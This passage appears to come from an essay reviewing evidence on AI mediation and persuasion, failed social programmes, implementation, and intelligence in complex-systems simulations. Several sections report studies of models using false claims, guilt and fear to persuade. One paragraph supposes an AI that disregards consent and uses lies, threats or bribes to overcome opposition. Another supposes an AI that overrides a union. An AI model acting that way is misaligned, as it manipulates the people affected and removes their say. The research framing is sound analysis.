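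The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Disagreement fell in groups with the AI mediator but not in groups that talked without one. The AI took seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. That speed may matter more than the modest preference for the AI's wording, because a city could consult far more people.

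People can agree on a statement more easily than on a law, because a statement can mention both the shopkeepers' losses and the teenagers' freedom, but the city must still decide whether to impose the curfew. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, in which people are supposed to speak for themselves and may go on disagreeing. In one survey experiment, respondents were less willing to join a deliberation if AI was involved.

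In a more recent trial, reported in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) asked 164 people to play an online seller in an angry dispute with a customer who believed they had received the wrong basketball jersey. An AI played the customer. A second AI mediated some of the disputes, an untrained person mediated others, and the rest had no mediator. Both kinds of mediator could see what each side cared about most. The AI mediators reduced negative emotion more than the human ones did and suggested more trade-offs. They may also have helped the two sides find deals that were better for both, but the evidence for this was only marginally significant. A professional mediator might have done better than the untrained ones. People can also split a refund, which makes this dispute easier than one about what parents owe their children.

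### How much can AI change political opinions?

A mediator looks for a proposal that people can accept without changing their views. An AI could also try to change those views. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in Britain talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes on average with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

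The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who were initially opposed. When they contacted some participants again a month later, 36–42% of the effect remained.

The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked 27% better than just telling it to be persuasive, while giving it information about the person added less than one point. But models told to use facts were also less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to invent information did not make it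 significantly more persuasive.

In the study, models trained with ten times as much computing moved people about 1.6 points further. On that trend, moving people another ten points would take about two million times as much computing. Training methods mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. The trend is weak evidence about a superintelligence, because computing is only a crude measure of intelligence and a superintelligence might find methods of persuasion that none of these models used.

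By 2026 AI was more persuasive than human experts in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with five groups of human persuaders. The groups included random members of the public and debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues themselves. Everyone except the members of the public had between four days and about six weeks of notice and could win up to £1,000.

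| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI's methods | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

None of the 275 individuals the researchers assessed on these political issues in the first two experiments did better than the AI. But when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. So the AI seems to have won through speed and volume, with no sign of deeper insight into people. This is little comfort to anyone arguing against it, because an AI in a real debate would have no reason to slow down.

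Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again, usually about ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. An AI that needed lasting support would probably have to keep talking to people, but if it needed only a single vote to go its way, it could try to persuade people shortly before that vote.

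### Will people act against their own interests?

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained humans at persuasion, by which they meant persuading people to act against their own interests. Moving an opinion slider from 40 to 55 doesn't meet that standard, because the person gives up nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor discount experiments in which people give a small bonus to charity, because people often do that anyway.

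*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* gives a good reason to measure behaviour separately from opinion. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade people in Britain to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. How much a version of the AI changed opinions was not significantly correlated with how many signatures it got (the correlations were 0.05 and 0.18). Facts changed people's opinions but had no special advantage in getting them to sign. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. An AI trying to win a dispute about a curfew might therefore do better by getting the shopkeepers to vote than by changing the parents' minds.

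Getting people to give away money is a slightly harder test. In the comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

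AI advice may have no such effect when the AI isn't told to persuade. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to charity if they won. Participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more convincing and trustworthy than another person's. They pledged an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, but these differences were not significant. ChatGPT had mostly gone along with the participants. When asked directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, but the amounts it suggested to participants averaged £36.70.

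The closest we have to a test of persuasion when serious self-interest is at stake is research on romance scams, in which a criminal spends weeks winning someone's affection and then asks for money. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants chatted for seven days with either a person or an AI posing as one. Afterward, 46% of those talking to the AI did what it asked, compared with 18% of those talking to a person, though complying with a researcher's request is a much smaller step than handing over one's savings.

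*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that their prediction is already proving false. It cites an experiment in which GPT-4 out-argued people in debates, and several cases of people who killed themselves or attempted violence after long conversations with chatbots. The debates measured opinions. These cases are terrible, but they can't show whether a trained human would have been more or less persuasive, and the chatbots may not have been trying to persuade anyone.

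The evidence so far contradicts any broad claim that the best human persuaders are near the limit of persuasion. The narrower prediction, about persuading people to act against their own interest, has survived mostly because nobody has tested it at high stakes. Narayanan and Kapoor make allowance for minor human faults such as limited patience, and one could argue that slow typing is another. A proper test would compare AI with experienced salespeople or con artists at getting people to do something they would badly regret, and no ethics board should approve it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) had to use invented investment funds and food supplements for this reason, and it compared the AI with printed information instead of human persuaders. The first clear evidence may therefore come from fraud statistics.

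### When does agreement count?

Akbulut and colleagues define persuasion as any attempt to change what someone believes or does, and manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. In their experiments on public policy, Gemini 3 Pro used tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency in 30.3% of its replies when the researchers told it to, and in 8.8% when they only gave it a hidden goal. The more manipulative version did not change significantly more minds about policy.

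Suppose an AI persuades the parents to accept the curfew by frightening them with invented robberies. The arguing would stop, but nobody would have answered the parents' objection, and their agreement would not give the city the right to confine their children, because it was based on false claims. To test whether an AI has resolved a dispute, we can ask whether people would still agree if they learned exactly how it had persuaded them.

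People can't easily apply this test. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between how much participants felt a persuader had lied and the share of its claims that were false. Even an honest AI could win an argument by making more claims than anyone has time to check. The parents might then agree sincerely without having had a fair chance to disagree.

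The need for legitimacy therefore limits an AI that respects consent. It would have to tell people what it was trying to do, give them time to check its claims and accept a refusal, so some disputes would stay open however clever it was. An AI that did not care about consent could use lies, threats or bribes, and would not need to settle the dispute. If its plans depended on the curfew, it would only need the parents to stop resisting; otherwise, it could let them and the shopkeepers keep arguing.

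## Why do social programmes fail, and would better planning save them?

Even if the shopkeepers and parents agreed on what to do about street crime, the city would still need a programme that worked. Governments have tried to reduce crime and poverty with job training, counselling, boot camps and many other programmes, and careful evaluations usually find that they changed little. Able people designed many of these programmes, so their record is probably the best evidence for the premise that greater intelligence does not solve wicked problems.

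A programme can fail because nobody knew what would work, because the people running it carried it out badly or late, or because someone whose cooperation it needed wanted something else. Greater intelligence helps more with ignorance than with disagreement, so we need to know which of these caused each failure before we can use the record of failed programmes as evidence about what intelligence could achieve.

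### The iron law of evaluation

The sociologist Peter Rossi proposed an "iron law" of evaluation, which states that the expected net effect of any large social programme is zero. He added a "stainless steel law", that better-designed evaluations are more likely to find no effect. The economist Jeffrey Liebman, in Vital City's *When ‘Can’t Miss’ Programs Fail*, cites a review of the ten most recent randomised trials of large US federal programmes. Nine found weak effects or none, and one found a meaningful but modest effect. Brown (2023), in *2020 Rossi Award Lecture*, thinks the iron law is somewhat overstated but agrees that failures far outnumber successes.

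The law professor Megan Stevenson makes the fullest case about crime in *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* (2023), which starts with a 2006 survey of fifty years of randomised trials. Researchers in these trials choose at random who gets a programme, so the people who get it and those who don't should otherwise differ only by chance. The survey found 122 trials that measured offending and had at least 100 participants. In 77 of them the result was in the desired direction, and in 29 the improvement was statistically significant.

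Those figures are poor, but useless programmes would have done worse. If none of the 122 had any effect, about 61 would have shown a favourable result by chance, and about three would have shown a significant benefit. Publication bias explains some of the difference, since researchers often don't write up trials that find nothing. The rest probably comes from programmes that worked, at least where researchers tested them.

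Stevenson's evidence on repeated trials is harder to answer. Governments and researchers choose the most promising programmes to test again, and later trials have usually not reproduced the first result.

| Programme | First result | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate arrest after a domestic violence call | Substantially fewer repeat incidents over six months | One of six new trials found a significant benefit |
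| Short, certain jail stays for breaking probation rules (Hawaii's HOPE) | Large falls in drug use and time in jail | No detectable improvement in trials at five sites |
| Therapy for young offenders and their families | Large falls in reoffending in four trials by the therapy's inventor | Close to zero across 15 trials, after a correction for publication bias |
| Teaching Chicago teenagers to "think slow" | 45–50% fewer arrests for violent crime | Close to zero for later groups |

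Stevenson compares a person's life to an orange in a large bowl. A programme can push the orange up the side, but it rolls back when the pushing stops. A job scheme may employ a former prisoner for six months, but whatever made it hard for them to find work is still there when the scheme ends.

Vital City, a policy magazine, published several replies to Stevenson. *The Hubris of Social Scientists* accepts her core claim. *The Case for Optimism* says she relies almost entirely on a survey from 2006, and points to dozens of newer trials with good results. It also blames many failed replications on poorly trained staff, heavy caseloads and high turnover. The Chicago researchers suspected that the quality of their counsellors had fallen as the programme grew. But Liebman notes that even exemplary programmes that pay close attention to implementation often have negligible effects. One of his examples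 is the Camden Coalition, which managed the care of patients who used hospitals unusually often. Ignorance about what works therefore seems to explain a good share of the failures.

Another reply, *Is Transformational Change the Only Thing That Matters?*, defends small gains. Sending more police to the streets with the most crime reduces reported crime a little, and Stevenson agrees that this has held up in many trials. City summer jobs for teenagers have also succeeded in several trials. One in Chicago found 43% less violent crime among participants over sixteen months, though such schemes don't seem to raise later wages or improve schooling on average.

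Small gains can add up. If seven programmes each cut robberies by 10%, and each acts on the robberies that the others don't prevent, together they cut robberies by about 52% (1 − 0.9^7). An AI might be much better than a city council at finding and combining many small effects, provided the effects are real and don't overlap.

### When help does harm

The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which began near Boston in 1939, is the best-known case of a generous programme that made things worse. Its staff matched 506 boys in pairs and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair to help. Counsellors visited these boys about twice a month for an average of five and a half years, and arranged tutoring, medical care and summer camps.

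Thirty years after the programme ended, the criminologist Joan McCord traced nearly all of the men. About two-thirds of the helped men who answered her questions said the help had been useful. Yet the helped men as a group had done worse than the men who got no help. Among those with a criminal record, 78% of the helped men had committed at least two crimes, compared with 67% of the others. The helped men were also more likely to show signs of alcoholism or serious mental illness.

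Weak implementation probably doesn't explain the harm, because McCord later found it among boys whose families had cooperated with the counsellors, and found more of it where the help had been longer and more intense. Nobody had objected to the programme's aim either. One possible cause is the summer camps, where boys may have encouraged each other to misbehave.

So the cause was ignorance, but intelligence alone could hardly have removed it in 1939. A very clever planner might have guessed that camps were risky but, without a similar trial to learn from, could not have known that the risk outweighed the benefits of five years of tutoring. Planners now have that result and others like it. Scared Straight took teenagers into prisons to frighten them away from crime, and the trials together suggest that it increased offending. *The Case for Optimism* counts the decline of that programme as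 a success for research, since ending a harmful programme is itself an improvement.

### Effects that shrink outside the journals

A nudge is a small change in how someone presents a choice, such as a simpler letter about a benefit or a reminder to pay a bill. "Nudge units" are teams that test such changes for governments. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudges in academic journals with all 126 trials run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States, which covered 23 million people. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the academic papers and 1.4 points in the units' trials.

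Poor execution by governments seems to explain little of the difference. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication explains about 70% of it. Many academic trials were small, and in a small trial a result has to be large to be statistically significant, whether it reflects a real effect or chance. If journals mostly print significant results, the average published effect will be much too high. Most of the remaining difference arises because the academic and government nudges covered different subjects and worked in different ways.

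About five of the 8.7 points were therefore never a real effect, and better implementation could not have produced them. A better planner would have expected less from the start. This doesn't take a superintelligence, since economists already have methods for correcting published averages. A gain of 1.4 points is still worthwhile, because it means 8% more people take up the service and rewording a letter costs very little.

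Cities often fail to use even the nudges they have tested. Thirty US cities ran 73 of these trials but later adopted the tested message in only 27% of cases, and they were little more likely to adopt it when the results were strong. They were much more likely to adopt a change to a letter they already sent than to start sending a new one. An AI assistant could plausibly fix this failure of implementation, for instance by updating the letter as soon as the results came in.

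### The same contract under a charity and a ministry

A trial in Kenya provides an unusually clean comparison of the same programme under two managers. Earlier trials had suggested that extra teachers on short contracts could raise test scores, partly because a teacher whose contract is ending has a reason to work hard. The government then decided to hire about 18,000 of them. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial run as part of this reform. The trial covered 192 government primary schools in 2010 and 2011, according to J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*. Some schools got a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, some through the Ministry of Education, and the rest got none.

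The charity's teachers raised test scores but the ministry's did not, although both groups had signed the same contract. Differences in training and experience explained little of the gap. Bold and colleagues traced it to poor implementation and the political response to the larger programme. The ministry was slower to hire and pay its teachers. The national teachers' union also opposed the reform and pressed the government to give contract teachers permanent jobs, and teachers expecting to be made permanent soon would have much less reason to fear the end of a short contract.

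Disagreement therefore caused part of what looks like weak implementation. An adviser who understood Kenyan politics could have warned the ministry that the union would fight, and might have found a compromise, such as permanent jobs for teachers whose pupils improved. But the union wanted secure jobs for its members. That aim didn't rest on a mistake, so more accurate predictions of the test scores would not have changed its position.

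### Seventy agreements in Oakland

In 1966 the Economic Development Administration (EDA), a US federal agency, announced a plan to spend about $23 million in Oakland, California, and create some 3,000 jobs, mainly for minorities. Its largest projects were an aircraft hangar and a marine terminal. *The EDA in Oakland* describes conditions that should have been ideal, with money available, local leaders who seemed willing, and little open conflict. Three years later the agency had spent only about $3 million and created very few jobs.

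Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied the case in their 1973 book *Implementation*. They found no villain and no dramatic event. The plan needed one agreement after another from federal officials, the port, the city, an airline and others, and each of them had different priorities and deadlines. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 agreements. If each has an independent probability *p* of going through, then

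chance that all *n* agreements go through = *p*^*n*

If a project needs 70 independent agreements and each has a 95% chance of being reached, the chance of reaching them all is about 2.8%. Even at 99% each, it is only about 49%, so a project can fail even when almost everyone supports it.

The trouble with this argument is that it proves too much. Governments do build ports and run pension schemes, which also need a great many agreements. In 1982 the policy scholar Elinor Bowen pointed out that an official who says no on Monday may say yes on Thursday. If a planner can ask *k* times, and each answer is independent of the others, the formula becomes

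chance of success = [1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*]^*n*

| Chance of a yes each time | One try | Two tries | Three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.8% | 84% | 99% |
| 90% | 0.06% | 49% | 93% |
| 80% | under 0.0001% | 6% | 57% |

Bowen also advised planners to bundle agreements, so that people settle several matters in one negotiation. If seventy agreements are grouped into ten bundles of seven, and each bundle has a 95% chance of being agreed in a single try, the plan has about a 60% chance of success. Planners can also win early supporters, who can make others more likely to agree, and drop the less important parts of a plan, which removes the agreements those parts would need.

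A tireless AI could contact all 70 offices every morning, notice when one was waiting for a form from another, and draft the form. Much of the delay in Oakland came from ordinary problems like this, and an AI would probably have prevented some of it.

Refusals are rarely independent, though. An official who says no because a project threatens her department's budget will probably say no again next week. If each agreement has a 1% chance of meeting a firm refusal like hers, a plan that needs 70 agreements has about a 49% chance (0.99^70) of meeting none, however often the planner asks. If all the refusals in the original example are firm, the chance stays at 2.8%. To get past a firm refusal, the planner has to offer the official something, find a way to proceed without her, or get someone to overrule her.

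Ernest Alexander's *Improbable Implementation* (1989) found no empirical basis for the probabilities in the original model and concluded that the model fits only one special case. So we can't use the arithmetic to estimate how likely real programmes are to fail. It does show why the mix of temporary and firm refusals matters so much, but nobody seems to have measured it.

A planner could also have avoided many of the agreements. Pressman and Wildavsky criticised the agency for paying for buildings first and hoping that jobs would follow. The agency could instead have paid employers a subsidy for each unemployed person they hired, which would have taken fewer steps and made the money conditional on hiring. A better thinker should be good at choosing simpler designs like this.

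### Programmes that worked

Smallpox was still infecting more than ten million people a year when the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign in 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The planners meant to vaccinate at least 80% of the population in affected countries. But in Nigeria in 1966, the American doctor William Foege had too little vaccine for that, so his team looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each one. This stopped the disease with far fewer doses, and the campaign adopted the method widely. A good idea made up for a shortage of vaccine, and Amodei expects intelligence to make up for shortages often.

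Smallpox was also an unusually tame problem. The rash was easy to recognise, the virus had no animal host, one vaccination protected people for years, and everyone agreed that success meant no more cases. The WHO's malaria eradication campaign, which began in 1955, had many of the same advantages in money and expertise, but mosquitoes became resistant to the insecticide and the WHO gave up on worldwide eradication in 1969. The smallpox campaign also relied partly on coercion, and vaccinators in India sometimes used force on people who refused.

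Doctors warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, but the companies that made it defended it for decades, so disagreement delayed its removal more than ignorance did. The United States began to phase it out in the 1970s, and the average level of lead in young children's blood has since fallen by more than 90%. The new rules made refineries change their product without requiring families to change how they lived. Lead damages children's brains, and some researchers think its removal explains part of the later fall in crime, though they disagree about how much.

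Giving people cash has also worked well against poverty. In a large trial in Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households. The recipients' spending rose, and so did that of neighbours who had received nothing, with very little inflation. Cash is less reliable for goals less directly tied to poverty. In the US trial Baby's First Years, 1,000 low-income mothers received either $333 or $20 a month, and the larger payments had produced no clear improvement in the children's development by age four. Liebman suggests that trials of social programmes should nearly always include a group that gets the programme's cost in cash, because the cash may well do more good.

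All three successes acted on their target fairly directly. Vaccination prevents smallpox, unleaded petrol keeps lead out of the air, and giving poor people money reduces their poverty. A counselling programme has to change how a teenager thinks, then how he acts among his friends, and the change has to last for years. A better planner might therefore look for more direct ways to achieve the same goal. Stevenson mentions two promising ones for crime, better street lighting and cleaning up vacant land, though at the time nobody had repeated those trials elsewhere.

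### Can AI predict which programmes will work?

Randomised trials are a good test of causal forecasting because they measure what a programme caused. If an AI could predict their results, a government could discard many bad programmes before paying for them.

The early evidence came from survey experiments, in which groups of people read different messages and then answer questions. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond in 70 such experiments. The predicted effects, calculated by comparing the simulated answers between groups, had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

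The published version, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Correlations between predicted and actual effects remained high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just remembering results. But its predicted effects were systematically too large, which is compatible with a high correlation. If three messages really change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points, predictions of 2, 4 and 6 correlate perfectly with the true effects. A city could use such predictions to pick the best message, but they would mislead it about whether the message is worth its cost. Accuracy was also lower in a second dataset of 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once, though it matched that of experts' pooled forecasts.

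Further training on past experiments helps. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, which improved its predictions for studies outside its training data. But producing believable answers is a different skill from predicting effects, as *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues. A model could give the exact share of parents who oppose a curfew and still be unable to predict how many a leaflet would win over.

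Field trials are closer to what a government needs, because they measure what people do in ordinary life. In one test on 276 field experiments from the economics literature, a system built on language models predicted the results correctly about 78% of the time. It had trouble with experiments on gender, ethnicity and social norms, a weakness that *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) also points out. A city would particularly want good advice on these subjects. Some of the published results may also have been in the models' training data.

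The newest work largely avoids that problem. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave AI models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, nearly all of which were randomised trials. The models had to predict the size of each effect without searching the internet, and Vivalt used only results that became public after each model's training ended. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

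Vivalt measures effects in standard deviations (SD), so that different outcomes are comparable. An effect of 0.1 SD would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 54th percentile. GPT-6 Astra's median error on 862 questions from 21 papers was 0.053 SD. The table shows average squared errors after subtracting the part that comes from chance in the trials themselves, which was possible for 19 of the 21 papers.

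| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predict no effect | 0.0383 |
| Predict the average effect in the other papers | 0.0323 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0245 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0145 |

The square roots of these figures give a typical true effect of about 0.20 SD and a typical error for Astra of about 0.12 SD. Astra removed more than half of the uncertainty by the squared measure, but it would still often confuse a modest success with a failure. Its estimates of its own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Five of the six models Vivalt tested gave 80% ranges that contained the result about 80% of the time.

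These are impressive results for forecasts that cost almost nothing. Measured against a baseline of always predicting the average effect, Astra's forecasts correspond to a correlation with the truth of very roughly 0.74, close to the planner with *r* = 0.71 in the earlier model of searching for programmes. But that planner was choosing among rival programmes with one goal, while Vivalt's questions cover many different outcomes. Predicting that a discount will affect purchases more than a leaflet affects wages may be easier than predicting which of two counselling programmes will prevent more robberies. Vivalt also warns that well-documented studies may be the easiest to forecast, and the paper does not compare the models with human experts on the same questions.

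The newer models forecast better than GPT-5.1 but differed little from each other. They may be approaching the lowest error possible for someone who has read only the study plan, or the similarity may be chance in a sample of 19 papers. Forecasts tended to be better for longer plans, which suggests that more information would improve them, as would more intelligence.

### How much failure could better planning remove?

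Better planning could probably remove much of the waste. Of the 122 crime trials, 29 found significant benefits. On the generous assumption that only those 29 programmes worked, and worked equally well, a government that funded all 122 equally would have spent about three-quarters of its money on programmes that did nothing. If it had identified the 29 in advance and expanded them without making them less effective, it would have achieved about four times as much for the same money. The real gain would be smaller, because forecasts contain errors and programmes tend to weaken as they grow.

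An AI that correctly predicted the failure of every programme on a city's list would save the city a lot of money but would not reduce crime. To do that, it would have to invent better programmes or combine those with modest effects, and past trials give only weak evidence about how much better the results could be. People have tested a few hundred ideas in trials, mostly small changes, because nobody can randomise a whole legal system. A superintelligence might find a much better idea among those nobody has tried, but it would probably still need trials to confirm that the idea works, and some of those would take decades, as in Cambridge-Somerville.

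Better planning could also remove much of the ordinary delay and carelessness, since software already helps with reminders, paperwork and staff training. It would do less about firm opposition, and the Kenyan trial suggests that some of what evaluators call weak implementation is opposition. An AI adviser could have told the ministry to pay its contract teachers on time and bargain with the union early. An AI with authority over the ministry could have paid the teachers itself and ignored the union. That might well have raised test scores, but the teachers would have lost their say over their own jobs.

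## Do more intelligent people and AI systems manage complex systems better?

We can't tell from the record of social programmes how much more a cleverer planner would have achieved, because nobody can give the same city to many different mayors and compare the results. Psychologists can make this comparison with simulations, and since the 1970s they have put people in charge of simulated towns, regions and companies to test whether the more intelligent people do better. AI systems now run simulated companies too, and have tried running a few small real ones.

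### Ten years as mayor of Lohhausen

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues began this research in the mid-1970s. One of their first simulations was Tanaland, an imaginary region in East Africa, where players had almost dictatorial power. One player improved medical care and the food supply. People lived longer and had more children, and all seemed well until the population outgrew the food supply and there was a famine.

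The player had missed the difference between linear and exponential growth. Suppose a region has 1,000 people and food for 1,500. Each year the food supply grows by enough for another 50 people, and the population grows by 4%. After ten years the surplus could feed 520 people, slightly more than the 500 at the start. By year 27 the region can't feed everyone. A player who watched only the current surplus would have had no warning for the first decade.

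Lohhausen, a simulated small town with a watch factory, was far more complicated. It had more than 2,000 connected variables, according to Buchner (1995) in *Basic Topics and Approaches to the Study of Complex Problem Solving*. Players governed the town for ten simulated years over eight two-hour sessions, and could change taxes, housing policy, working conditions and leisure facilities. The researchers deliberately kept the goal vague, telling players only to make sure the town prospered. Players heard that many young people had no work, that transport links were poor and that the swimming pool needed new tiles, and had to decide for themselves what mattered.

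Some players did well and others ruined the town. Dörner (1983) compared these two extremes in a lecture, *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität*. The good players worked out what they wanted "prosperity" to mean and stuck to it. The bad ones acted like a repair service, dropping each problem as soon as a more conspicuous one appeared. Good players also made more decisions, backed up each main measure with several smaller ones, and checked more often whether their approach was working.

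Under pressure, some of the bad players became aggressive. In one simulation a player turned a village into a forced-labour camp behind barbed wire. Another responded to a famine by saying that people must tighten their belts and suffer for their grandchildren. Others got headaches, missed appointments, or started debating the purpose of the experiment.

Dörner said in the lecture that intelligence did not explain the difference between good and bad players. Neither did education, and scientists did no better than humanities students. Dörner and Funke (2017) report in *Complex Problem Solving* that staying calm and switching easily between analysing details and looking at the whole predicted success in Lohhausen. If these findings were right, they were good evidence for the wickedness objection, since intelligence seemed to be no use in a game with a vague goal, hidden information and side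 effects.

### How better measurement changed the result

The early result was weaker than it looked. Someone who plays a game once may do well or badly by luck, and Süß and Kretzschmar (2018), in *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance*, compare this with judging people by a test that has one question. Unreliable scores hide real correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the game score)

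Reliability is 1 if a measure ranks people the same way every time and 0 if it ranks them at random. Suppose the true correlation between intelligence and skill at governing is 0.5, the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.9, and one game has a reliability of 0.3. The expected correlation between test scores and game scores is 0.26. In a study of 40 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be statistically significant, so the researchers would probably report that intelligence made no difference. If everyone played eight comparable games and the researchers averaged the scores, the expected correlation would rise to about 0.42.

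The vague goal also meant that a low score might reflect a disagreement about values. For example, a player might decide that prosperity meant housing everyone, while the researchers also counted the money in the town's treasury. The evidence for calm and confidence had a weakness too because, as Buchner notes, researchers measured players' self-confidence after the game, when the players already knew how they had done.

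Later researchers used more reliable simulations and found a clear relationship between intelligence and performance. *Complex problem solving and intelligence* (Stadler, Becker and colleagues, 2015) combined 47 studies with 13,740 participants and found an average correlation of 0.43. The correlation depended heavily on the type of simulation, as Süß and Kretzschmar's breakdown shows. The last column converts each correlation into the chance that the more intelligent of two random people also does better, assuming both scores follow a bell curve.

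| Simulations | Correlation with intelligence | Chance that the more intelligent person does better |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 64% |
| Realistic scenarios | 0.34 | 61% |
| Very small artificial systems | 0.58 | 70% |

The highest figure comes from the tamest problems, small systems with a few variables and a fixed target. The versions designed for international school tests involved devices such as ticket machines and MP3 players. Dörner and Funke doubt that such tasks measure complex problem solving. *When Less Is Less*, a comment by researchers who had helped develop both kinds of simulation, makes a similar criticism and adds that the evidence for the small systems' validity consists mostly of correlations with school grades. So 0.34 is probably the better guide to how much intelligence helps in governing a town, though poor reliability may make that figure too low.

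Intelligence also seems to help mainly by helping people learn. Süß and Kretzschmar had 137 Berlin students run a simulated shirt factory twice. Reasoning ability predicted their results, mostly because the better reasoners knew more about how the factory worked. Buchner describes an experiment in which people controlled the same set of equations under two sets of labels. When the labels described an abstract machine with dials, people learned how it worked, and those with more learning ability learned more. When the labels described a cherry tree that needed water, light and warmth, people learned nothing and their ability made no difference, presumably because they relied on what they already believed about trees. Intelligence might likewise be of little help to a mayor who already has a firm theory of crime.

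Greater intelligence helps people manage complex systems, but a correlation of 0.34 leaves most of the differences in their performance unexplained. This contradicts the strong version of the wickedness objection but is compatible with the weak one.

### What Swedish leaders' test scores show

Data on real leaders might be better evidence than data on students playing mayor. Barak and Edelman use a table from a study by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, which used Swedish men's cognitive scores from military entrance tests. The second column shows how many standard deviations (SD) each group's average score was above the average for all the men tested.

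| Occupation | Score above average (SD) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were what mattered most for leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of test scorers, about three standard deviations above average. They accept that intelligence is more than a test score, but expect processing speed to be AI's main advantage over people. The figures fit their view that cognitive skill matters less for long-range decisions than for work such as medicine or engineering.

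But the table shows who gets each job, and that can differ from who does it well. Medical schools select students largely by grades and test results, so doctors would have high scores even if people with lower scores could treat patients just as well. Voters and party members choose candidates without asking for test results.

A leader also needs several traits at once. Suppose the heads of large companies are the top 1 in 1,000 people on whatever mixture of qualities gets someone the job. If intelligence were the only quality, they would average about 3.4 SD above the mean in intelligence. They actually average 0.85 SD above it, which is about what we would expect if intelligence had a correlation of 0.25 with the whole mixture (0.25 × 3.4). This modest correlation supports Barak and Edelman's claim that other things matter more. But intelligence could still be useful to every chief executive,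 even though few of them are geniuses.

Barak and Edelman reply that chief executives' pay is so high that companies would surely hire smarter ones if this helped. But there may be hardly any to hire. If intelligence and the other qualities were unrelated, only one person in 100,000 would be in the top 0.1% for intelligence and the top 1% for the other qualities. In Sweden, which has about ten million people, that would be around 100 people, including children and pensioners. The average score in the table also rises with company size, whereas Barak and Edelman's account implies that cognitive skill should help less in running larger companies, since this involves more people and probably longer plans.

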